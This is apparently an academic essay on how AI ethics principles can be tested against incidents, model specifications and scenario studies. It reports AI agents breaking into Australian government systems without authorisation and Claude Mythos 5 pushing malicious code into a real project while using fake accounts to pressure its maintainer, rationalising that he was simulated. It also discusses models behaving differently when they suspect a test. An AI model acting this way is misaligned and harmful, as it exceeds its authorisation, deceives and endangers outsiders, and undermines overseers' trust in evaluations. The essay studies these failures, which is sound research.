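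The first decision was to run the model on the live internet without the full safeguards. A reviewer must ignore the July incident when judging this decision, because it had not happened yet. But OpenAI knew in June that the model had fewer safeguards than its products, and an agent that can search websites can also try to get past their barriers. Under the OECD text, systems should not pose "unreasonable" security risks. The risk here came from the model's abilities and access, whatever the topic of its task, so it would have been a poor defense to argue that a question about skin medicines posed very little risk.

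OpenAI probably did not follow the safety principle, but the evidence is incomplete because the published documents do not show what its staff discussed before the run. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and more monitoring. These measures show that it could restrict such a model, but they do not prove that a careful person would have added them before the accident.

The decision to wait 29 days is more useful for testing a principle. Under the OECD's transparency principle, AI actors should commit to "responsible disclosure regarding AI systems". The principle sets no deadline and does not mention break-ins. In computer security, responsible disclosure means privately telling a system's owner about a flaw so they can fix it. OpenAI did this in September, so it could claim to have complied.

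Australia's 2019 principles are more specific, since they call for oversight bodies to receive "timely, accurate, and complete information". But these qualities can conflict. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. In effect, it put completeness ahead of timeliness. There was some reason for this, since a half-finished report can mislead people. But OpenAI had found a flaw in a government server that somebody else might also find, and Services Australia could have started fixing it without knowing anything else about the investigation.

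The wait did not produce an accurate report either. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Later that month, it said the model had retrieved credentials. The error does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to wait in August, when it could still expect the investigation to get the facts right, but it gives other companies a reason not to assume that a delay will make their reports more reliable.

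In Whittlestone and colleagues' terms, this was a practical tension, not a strict trade-off. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and a full account later, and it now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. EU data protection law already works this way for personal data breaches. A company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach and may supply the remaining details in stages.

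For this decision, the disclosure principle was unclear about when to report. Whether OpenAI also failed to follow it depends on what counts as "timely", but a 29-day wait while the flaw remained open seems too long on any sensible reading. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called both the timing and the method of disclosure "inadequate". The department is not neutral, because another part of the government had been slow to pass on the warning. But *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI had itself admitted in September that it should have notified the government promptly. Its chief strategy officer faced questions from Australian lawmakers in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI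 sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

### A comparison without a break-in

The agent's visit to the Institute of Health and Welfare is a useful comparison. OpenAI says the material its agents downloaded there appears to have been public, and their attempts to bypass access controls failed. OpenAI had made the same decisions in both cases, which differed in whether the website kept the agent out.

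It follows that if OpenAI breached the safety principle by running the model as it did, it also breached it at the institute, where nothing happened. The harm at Services Australia also depended on the agency's own security. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, which suggests that it accepted this point.

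A better comparison would include training runs in which the model met a barrier and stopped. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To learn which precautions worked, an outsider would need to know how many of those runs had live internet access and what the harmless ones had in common.

### Who owed disclosure to whom

An AI agent cannot usefully be treated as a duty-bearer, because nobody can fine it or ask it to resign. OpenAI's duties stay with the company, even though its statement that the model took actions "we had not authorised it to take" is presumably true. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

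OpenAI was not the only organisation with information that others needed. The table sets out four duties of disclosure and how long each took.

| Who owed it | To whom | Why they needed to know | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Services Australia | To fix the flaw and find out what the agent had taken | 29 days after OpenAI documented the breach |
| Services Australia | The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | To look for similar intrusions elsewhere | 5 days after the email |
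| Services Australia | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials | To decide how the government should respond | 9 days after the email |
| The government | The public | To judge how well the company and the agency had protected a public system | About two weeks after the email |

The delays within government had a different cause from OpenAI's. PM&C found that the procedures were well designed for handling malicious attacks, but not for a novel incident of this kind. Staff were unsure how new the incident was, so they treated it as a technical flaw and did not consider its wider implications early enough. The closest of the six findings is that the procedure did not cover the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia also waited until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details, although the email had offered a briefing.

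In hindsight, OpenAI should have reported its own system's break-in to someone with the authority to act on it. The public inbox it used is the right place for an outsider to report a flaw. Bot Mutiny also cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister in September and, according to the minister, did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether they met before or after the email arrived, or whether Altman knew of the breach at the time. If he did not know, the failure was that OpenAI did not require anyone inside the company to tell him.

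Australia now plans to make some of these duties law. According to Information Age, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and intends to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents "rapidly". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also reports the planned regulator. The review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. These measures would make the principle of accountability more specific by stating who has the duty. However, "rapidly" would still have to be defined as a number of hours, or another company could repeat OpenAI's argument.

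### How a breach with minor effects can be serious

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" and said its direct implications were minor. Both judgements can be right, regardless of what the agent found.

Luck can affect how serious an incident is. Suppose ten companies each put a poorly protected agent on the internet, and nine of the agents reach only statistics while the tenth reaches patients' records. All ten companies made the same decision with the same information. A regulator that penalised only the tenth would be punishing bad luck, and would give the other nine little reason to change.

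The delay also created a risk that someone else would find the flaw. OpenAI knew about it for 29 days before Services Australia did. If there had been a 1% chance each day of someone else finding it, the chance over those 29 days would have been 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. The 1% is invented, but even a much lower figure would matter on a server connected to a national health scheme.

A breach can also wrong people without injuring them. Someone who picks a neighbour's lock to read a cookbook has wronged the neighbour even if nothing is missing. Similarly, the agent used a public server in ways its owner had not allowed, and the people who paid for the server heard about it three months later.

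PM&C's further reason is that the incident mattered mainly because it showed how ready Australia was for more capable AI systems, and less for its direct effects. This is true, but it is a reason to study the breach, not to blame OpenAI more severely, since OpenAI is not responsible for the daily inbox check. It is easy to confuse how much the breach reveals with how much blame OpenAI deserves, especially for a government that would prefer to discuss the company's failings.

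### How the databases collect and label incidents

Few incidents come with tabled emails, so researchers who want many cases usually turn to databases. The public AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, mostly links to news stories. Its editors check these and group stories about the same event under one number. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also depends on contributors, and it can include systems that attracted criticism without proven harm. The OECD's monitor relies largely on software that scans the news, groups articles about the same event and assigns labels, including which of the OECD's principles the event seems to concern.

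The Medicare case shows how much an entry depends on the person or program that writes it. OpenAI's models also accessed systems at a Victorian health department, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Institute of Health and Welfare. An editor could record this as one incident or as four, which would change any count of incidents. An editor who worked from news summaries might also mislabel it. ABC News describes the hacked site as belonging to a health department, so an editor could confuse Services Australia with the Victorian department. Smalley and Greig write that the portal contained private information but that the agents did not access medical records. A coder who relied only on the first statement might record a breach of patients' privacy.

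### Studies that sort incidents into categories

Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, directly compared incidents with principles. They selected 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, mainly from the AI Incident Database, and developed categories as they read instead of starting with a fixed list. They identified 13 areas of use, such as self-driving cars and recruitment, and eight kinds of ethical problem. The most common problems were poor performance (48 incidents), racial discrimination (38) and threats to physical safety (32). Privacy came up in 12 incidents and mental health in four. An incident could have several problems, so the totals add up to more than 150.

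The two researchers coded the incidents separately and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders' average was 0.94, which is very high. Alpha was only 0.44 for AI recruitment, because one coder counted dismissals decided by AI as recruitment and the other counted them as supervision of employees. Alpha can be low for rare categories even when coders agree on most incidents. If one coder had put ten of the 150 incidents under recruitment, and the other only three of those ten, alpha would be about 0.44 even though they agreed on 143 incidents.

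High agreement shows that two people used the labels in the same way, which is easier when they designed the labels together. It does not show that the labels identify what went wrong. Another pair of researchers might have developed different categories from the same incidents and agreed just as closely.

Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) recorded more of the background in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*. They analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, and sorted them into 13 types across four stages of an AI system's life. They also recorded the causes, the people or organisations responsible, who disclosed the incident, and its effects. Many incidents resulted from poor decisions by organisations or from breaking the law, and few led to legal action or corrective measures. Information about causes is closer to what a test of principles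 needs, because a principle could have changed an organisation's decision.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, along with the attached news reports, to study what happened afterwards. An identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability, and responses depended on who had built the system, who had been harmed and how badly. These findings are more relevant to a principle of accountability than a count of topics, because they concern whether anyone had to answer for the harm. However, where the news reports show no response, journalists may simply have stopped covering the incident.

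### Why matching labels is weak evidence

Wei and Zhou compared their results with the three most common principles in the review by Jobin and colleagues, and concluded that incidents and guidelines were consistent. Discrimination corresponds to justice and fairness, and physical safety to non-maleficence. The match is much looser for transparency, the most common principle, which was not one of their eight categories. They argued that a lack of transparency had caused many of the failures, because nobody can predict how a system will behave if even its developers cannot explain it. They may be right, but they added this interpretation after the coding, and their agreement scores do not cover it.

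Even a perfect match between incidents and principles would reveal little about whether the principles guide action. If principles had no effect, AI systems would still sometimes discriminate against people and injure them, and researchers could still classify these events under fairness and non-maleficence. These categories are so broad that a mismatch would be more surprising. The match may also be partly circular, since drafters who had read about discriminatory software would naturally include a principle against discrimination.

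Incident records alone cannot show whether following a principle reduces harm. Suppose that hospitals deploy 1,000 diagnostic programs, and that half of the hospitals follow a principle requiring tests on local patients. In one scenario, ten of the 500 tested programs injure someone, compared with 40 of the 500 untested ones. In another, 25 programs in each group do. A database would hold 50 safety incidents in both scenarios, and the labels would match the principle of non-maleficence equally well. Yet in the first scenario the injury rate is 2% for tested programs and 8% for untested ones, while in the second it is 5% for both groups. To distinguish the two scenarios, researchers need to know whether each hospital followed the principle and how many programs caused no harm.

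A coder could also reasonably match the Medicare breach to the principles of security, transparency and accountability. But the labels would be the same if OpenAI had phoned Services Australia on 12 August. They leave out the 29 days, which are the best evidence in the case of what the disclosure principle lacked.

Wei and Zhou call the guidelines too theoretical and vague, and do not claim that the match proves they work. They hope that real incidents will help drafters make the guidelines more practical. Incidents are well suited to this. For example, a drafter who reads about the Medicare breach will probably think to add a deadline.

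Measures of ethical performance have a similar weakness. A 2025 review found 791 such measures in published research, and about 90% of them fell under just four principles. A company could do well on most of these measures and still have no procedure for telling a foreign government that the company's AI agent has broken into its systems.

### What news-based records leave out

OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for six weeks when Albanese announced it in late September, and until then a database built on news reports had nothing to record. Hadan and colleagues found that developers and organisations that use AI rarely report incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that causes known only inside these organisations are missing or under-represented in their results. This matters for the six findings because a news story can often show that something went wrong, but a researcher needs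 to know what staff were told and what they discussed to distinguish an unclear principle from one that staff ignored. OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, later disclosed similar incidents outside Australia, so other breaches may well have gone unreported.

The records also cover some countries more than others. Of Wei and Zhou's 150 incidents, 89 were in the United States, China or the United Kingdom and 40 were global, which leaves 21 for the rest of the world. They point out that many AI companies are based in those three countries. But a database built on news will also contain more incidents from places where journalists cover technology and can get public records. If one country has 100 incidents and its press reports 40, while another has 200 and its press reports ten, the first will appear to have four times as many incidents when it actually has half as many. The same caution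 applies to trends. The number of incidents in their sample peaked in 2016, fell until 2019 and reached a new high in 2020, which could reflect changes in AI or in how much attention journalists paid to it.

Automated labelling allows a database to cover far more news than human editors could read, but it can record a plausible guess as fact. The OECD monitor's entry on the Grok images, for example, described all of them as non-consensual. Anyone who counted violations of consent from such entries would repeat the mistake.

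Knight and colleagues examined 14 repositories of AI cases and found that few recorded ethical concepts. A hospital looking for examples of how others had handled a conflict between privacy and safety would have trouble finding them, even if the repositories contained some. Adding the concepts would make searching easier, but testing a principle would also require the wording that applied, who had the duty, and the date when that person or organisation first knew of the problem. Editors could add these details when documents become available.

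## Written principles for AI models, tested on scenarios and real incidents

Incident databases seldom record which principle applied to a case. The link between principles and cases is easier to trace for AI models, because some developers now write down the principles and rules their models should follow. Such a document is usually called a model specification, though Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. A specification is also easier to test than a principle for officials or companies, because researchers can give a model the same invented case many times, change one detail and compare the responses.

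### How a written principle enters training

A specification has no effect on a model until the developer uses it in training. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI:

1. Critique. Developers start with a model that follows almost any instruction, and give it harmful requests. A separate copy of the model criticises each response in the light of one principle, picked at random.
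2. Revision. The original model rewrites its response to meet the criticism. These two steps repeat several times with new principles, and the developers then train a new model on the revised responses.
3. Preference judgement. The new model writes pairs of responses, and a model acting as judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
4. Reinforcement learning. Further training makes the kind of response that the judge preferred more likely.

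Suppose a user asks how to read his wife's messages without her noticing, and the principle is respect for privacy. The model first drafts instructions, then criticizes the draft because the wife has not agreed, and revises it to decline the request. After training on many such examples, the model tends to decline similar requests even without being shown the principle. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through the written rules before it responds.

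In Constitutional AI, a model interprets the written principles both when it critiques responses and when it judges which response is better. The finished model therefore learns that interpretation, even if the drafters would have disagreed with it.

### Rules, examples and judgement

Developers revise their specifications, so a comparison has to name the versions. OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 relied heavily on detailed rules and worked examples. In one example, a tobacco company asks for a business plan, and the model should write it without raising moral concerns. Anthropic's constitution of May 2023 left far more to the model's judgement. It was mostly a list of short instructions for choosing between two responses. One instruction, quoted by He and colleagues, was to prefer whichever response did most to promote freedom, equality and brotherhood.

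He and colleagues explain that precise legal rules are clear but adapt badly to situations their drafters did not foresee, while broad standards adapt better but need someone to interpret them. Legislators can write somewhat broad laws because courts and agencies will interpret them in public, and higher courts can correct lower ones. A model in training has no such institutions, so vague wording in its principles is riskier.

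Worked examples settle the cases they describe, but a model still has to decide which other cases are similar in the ways that matter, an old problem in casuistry. All five OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They think this contradicted the specification, partly because of the tobacco example. But that essay would be hard to write without false claims, while a business plan for a legal product need not contain any.

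### Scenarios that force a choice between values

Zhang and colleagues looked for places where specifications give models conflicting or insufficient guidance. They started from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations with users, and sampled 150,000 random pairs. Three AI models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user preparing to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The conflicting values are "task adherence" and "business optimization".

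The same models also wrote variants in which the user already strongly favoured one of the values, which makes it harder to give a neutral response. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, from which Zhang and colleagues selected a more varied 300,000.

Twelve models responded to the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each actual response to the closest description. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation (SD) of the models' scores, using whichever value divided the models more:

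disagreement = the larger of (SD of scores on value 1) and (SD of scores on value 2)

For example, suppose six models score 5 on task adherence and six score 2. The mean is 3.5 and every score is 1.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. A standard deviation that high means at least two models are three or more points apart. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

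Companies train their models differently, so disagreement between their models does not reveal a fault in any one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the five OpenAI models, which shared a specification. Three judge models (one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) read the specification and decided by majority whether each response complied. If the five responses differ widely, at least one should comply with a clear and consistent specification, so if all five fail, there may have been no way to comply.

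All five responses failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Within the second group, the rate was 0.7% for the least divisive scenarios and 9.7% for the most divisive.

Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and found three kinds of problem, which correspond to three of the six findings:

- Principles conflicted. A request for risky information might come from a legitimate researcher. Refusing would go against the principle "assume best intentions", while answering would go against the safety rules.
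- A principle was unclear. Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both responses violated the rule to keep an objective point of view, but it is hard to give such advice without favouring some value.
- The specification did not cover a difference that mattered. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. All the responses complied, so the specification did not favour the more helpful refusals.

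The percentages depend heavily on the judges. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was a moderate 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a response, all five responses would have failed in 49.4% of the most divisive scenarios instead of 9.7%.

In one case, the judges disagreed about a refusal to use slang and emojis to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust. Google's model judged the refusal compliant because an assistant may push back against a request that is not in the user's interest. Anthropic's model judged it non-compliant because users may have their own material rewritten. Such disagreements are further evidence that the specification's wording is unclear, but they also make it hard to know how often the specification contradicts itself.

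### Ambiguity as a problem that courts already face

He and colleagues compare writing a model's constitution to legislating, and the model's use of it to judging. They gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and had it operate a lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. The laws do not specify whether locking people in a lift counts as harm.

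American courts can limit such surprises by striking down laws that are too vague to guide conduct and by giving no effect to two provisions that truly contradict each other. They also follow earlier rulings, which some AI researchers have adapted as an alternative to principles. Constitutional AI has no established equivalent of these safeguards, and its drafters leave no legislative record to show what they meant.

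To measure the ambiguity, He and colleagues turned Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 rules and asked five models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did not all agree in more than 85% of conversations.

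The conversion probably made the rules look worse than the originals, because Anthropic had asked which of two responses better fitted a principle, whereas He and colleagues asked whether a single response satisfied it. A judge could more easily choose which of two soup recipes is kinder to humanity than decide whether one recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

He and his colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell the judges how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the 12 reading methods helped.

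The other remedy was to have a model rewrite the rule. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the readings find that a response complies, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. One original rule, that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, had an average entropy of 0.265. The revised rule, that responses must "not promote or condone" them, averaged 0.027. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, but readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the original.

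However, a neutral answer to whether torture is ever justified would satisfy the revised rule but break the original. The revised rule therefore fails the first condition for specification, that any act satisfying the narrower norm must also satisfy the general one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements do not guarantee that a rule does what its drafters intended.

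### How context shifts a model's moral judgements

Even a clear rule may have less influence on a model when the details of a case change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this on 22 models with 302 dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a choice between keeping and breaking one of the ten moral rules of Bernard Gert, the critic of principlism. They then varied the dilemmas in up to three ways:

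- They stated the benefit of breaking the rule explicitly, such as preventing greater loss of life.
- They added vivid details of suffering, such as terrified screams.
- They replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a member of the family.

Each model answered every version 60 times. If it broke the rule in 12 answers to the original (20%) and 18 to a variation (30%), the shift was 10 percentage points. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 points. Models that broke the rules less often in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so developers could not assume that a model with a good record on standard cases would be steady when the details changed.

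In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers shifted too, most in response to family ties (12 points) and least in response to explicit benefits (8 points). Explicit benefits had the largest average effect on the models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did.

Some sensitivity to context is desirable, and a particularist would expect it. Many people think they owe more to their own child than to a stranger, so the family variation changes a fact that may matter morally. The other two variations only describe the same outcome more forcefully, so a shift there is harder to defend. The experiment cannot determine how large a shift should be. A specification could help by stating which circumstances may change a verdict, but its drafters would first have to agree on them.

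### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and some safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

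In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote during the run that the website it was using seemed real, but it still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

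The institute's own choices contributed. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration mistake left the exercise with no apparent solution, and that the testers did not tell the models to avoid manipulating people. The institute said it had previously been "not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the worst run for the institute, this time without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. In some replays the model continued the task while another program simulated the results of its actions. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer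 and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, the model's answers usually described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Still, the direct prohibition worked far better than the facts about the maintainer, which gives some support to people who want more specific principles.

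Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported this claim. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the aim of completing the task probably drove it, but they lacked the training data to confirm the cause.

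Five of the six other models in this comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the seven models.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, so its criticism of its own product deserves some weight, but its view of its newer models needs more caution. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three later Anthropic models.

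XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the later models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the low rates do not show how they would behave if they did not suspect a test.

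### Vague principles, misread situations and principles not acted on

An earlier Anthropic assessment, published in September 2026, helps to separate kinds of failure. It covers four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. For Mythos 5, which was involved in another incident, making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

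The table sets out three kinds of failure, how to recognise each one and what may help.

| What went wrong | How to recognise it | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle was vague | Judges with the same facts disagree about what it requires | The rule about "humanity's benefit" | Rewording and worked examples |
| The model misread the situation | It acts differently once it has the right facts | Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Better information, and checks before acting |
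| The model stated the principle but did not act on it | It gives the right verdict when asked and still acts against it | Mythos 5 in the institute's replay | Different training, monitoring and outside limits |

The real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Opus 4.7 misread its situation, but it was also reckless to attack a real company without checking. Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated, which looks like a misreading, but correcting the facts did not stop it. In July, Anthropic described three of its four incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

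Of the six findings, "the principle was not followed" best fits the institute's incident. Ordinary principles of honesty and avoiding harm clearly cover using fake accounts to deceive a stranger. But this finding does not distinguish a model that misread the facts from one that had the facts right and attacked anyway, and better information would help only in the first case.

A model's failure also does not establish who was responsible. Writing about a different incident, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigations focused on a model's behaviour risk helping the company defend itself, by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions. The objection applies here too, since people decided to connect the models to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security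 Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in several recent incidents was a lack of monitoring. Studying the model is still useful, because a developer needs to know whether to rewrite a principle or change the training.

### What scenarios and incidents can each show

Researchers can use invented scenarios to look for conflicts before anyone gets hurt and to estimate how often a model fails. The July incident alone could not have shown whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Researchers tested this in the replays by changing only that information.

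Scenarios can also show that a model behaved well for the wrong reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues. When it held back, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was that the attack would be impractical, not that it would exceed the limits of the exercise, so it might attack more often if attacks were easier.

The main weakness of scenarios is that a model may notice they are invented. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. Scenarios also cover only what their designers thought to include. Until after the incidents, Anthropic had no test in which a security exercise mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its checks before release did not reveal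 how serious the problem was.

Incidents also reveal how people and safeguards perform. In the Medicare portal breach, the most informative evidence was how long OpenAI took to warn the agency, which no test of the model could have shown. Incidents also involve real people who can be wronged. The model's attack on a real maintainer's project raised the question of what the institute and Anthropic owed that person, which a simulated attack would not have raised.

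## Starting from past cases and existing norms

A model specification begins with principles, and its drafters add examples to show what the principles mean. Some researchers have tried the reverse order. People judge particular cases first, and an AI model decides each new case by comparing it with those. Others would hold AI to the rules that medicine, science and other fields already have. Either approach could begin without a new list of AI principles, but both run into problems that principles help to solve.

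### How to build a case repository

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed that AI models consult a collection of judged cases, much as lawyers consult earlier rulings. They developed the method with requests for legal advice:

1. Collect seed cases. They gathered 33, many from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users, whose data it sells, asks for a legal strategy.
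2. Ask experts which features matter. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer. For the game company, their choice depended on where it operated, what data it collected, what its terms of service said, whether its advertisers collected data too, and whether children played.
3. Vary those features. The model GPT-4 rewrote the case so that the advertisers collected no data, collected data but kept it to themselves, or shared it with the company.
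4. Gather public judgements. Crowd workers rate how appropriate each response is, and how likely it is to harm them or anyone else who asks the same question. They can also correct cases that make no sense.
5. Retrieve similar cases. When a new request arrives, the model looks up the judged cases closest to it and uses them, along with broader policies, to choose a response.

People can agree on a case without agreeing on a principle, which is one attraction of starting from cases. A parent and an advertising executive may disagree about privacy in general, but both might want a chatbot to ask whether children play the game before it gives advice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Feng and colleagues described how to build the repository, but did not test whether it improved a model's responses.

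### Past decisions compared with written guidelines

Chen and Zhang ran such a test in *Case Law Grounding* (2025, first posted in 2023). For each new case, a program retrieved the 15 past cases with the most similar wording. A person or a language model then marked each past case as a precedent, or as not applicable because it differed in some important way. The outcomes of the precedents determined the decision in the new case.

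Suppose a Reddit comment invites readers to join a chat group about a game. Of the 15 most similar past comments, moderators removed the nine that advertised other groups and kept the six that only discussed games. Someone who accepts the nine adverts as precedents and rejects the other six has thereby decided to remove the comment.

In one task, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale, trying to match the ratings of either people who had seen toxic posts without being targeted or people who had also been targeted. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 members of the Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers. For comparison, participants and models also made decisions using the existing written guidelines. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate participants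 and models were with precedents than with the guidelines.

| Community or group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts, also a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games (Reddit) | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The last community, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, was unusually lenient about what members could post. Chen and Zhang suggest that this may have left less for precedents to clarify.

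Participants also read the past cases and gave their own verdicts without having to follow them. In the first four groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines. Showing people the cases as examples therefore did little, and most of the gain came from making precedents binding. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, as its free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions made with guidelines.

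"Accurate" here means matching what the community or group had decided. Past decisions predict moderators' habits better than guidelines do, which is not very surprising, since the decisions contain information about those habits that guidelines leave out. If moderators had been quicker to remove complaints about racism than other complaints, a method that copied this bias would have scored well.

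### What has followed since 2023

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges because both must apply general language and past decisions to new situations. He posted the essay in May 2026 but wrote most of it in 2024, when nobody had yet used a case repository to train a language model. He argues that rules and cases each make the other more specific. In H. L. A. Hart's account of law, a rule has a clear core and vague edges, and each decided case clarifies a little more of those edges.

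But people also need rules to interpret cases. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church as an example to his son. The boy cannot tell just from watching which parts of the act to copy, such as whether it matters which hand his father used. Casuists have the same difficulty deciding which similarities between cases count. Another legal philosopher, Ronald Dworkin, thought that values resolve this difficulty. His ideal judge discards interpretations that do not fit the important earlier decisions, then picks the remaining one that shows the law in the best moral light. The judge could therefore treat a few unjust rulings as mistakes. But if most of the earlier rulings were unjust, the requirement of fit could rule out the just interpretation.

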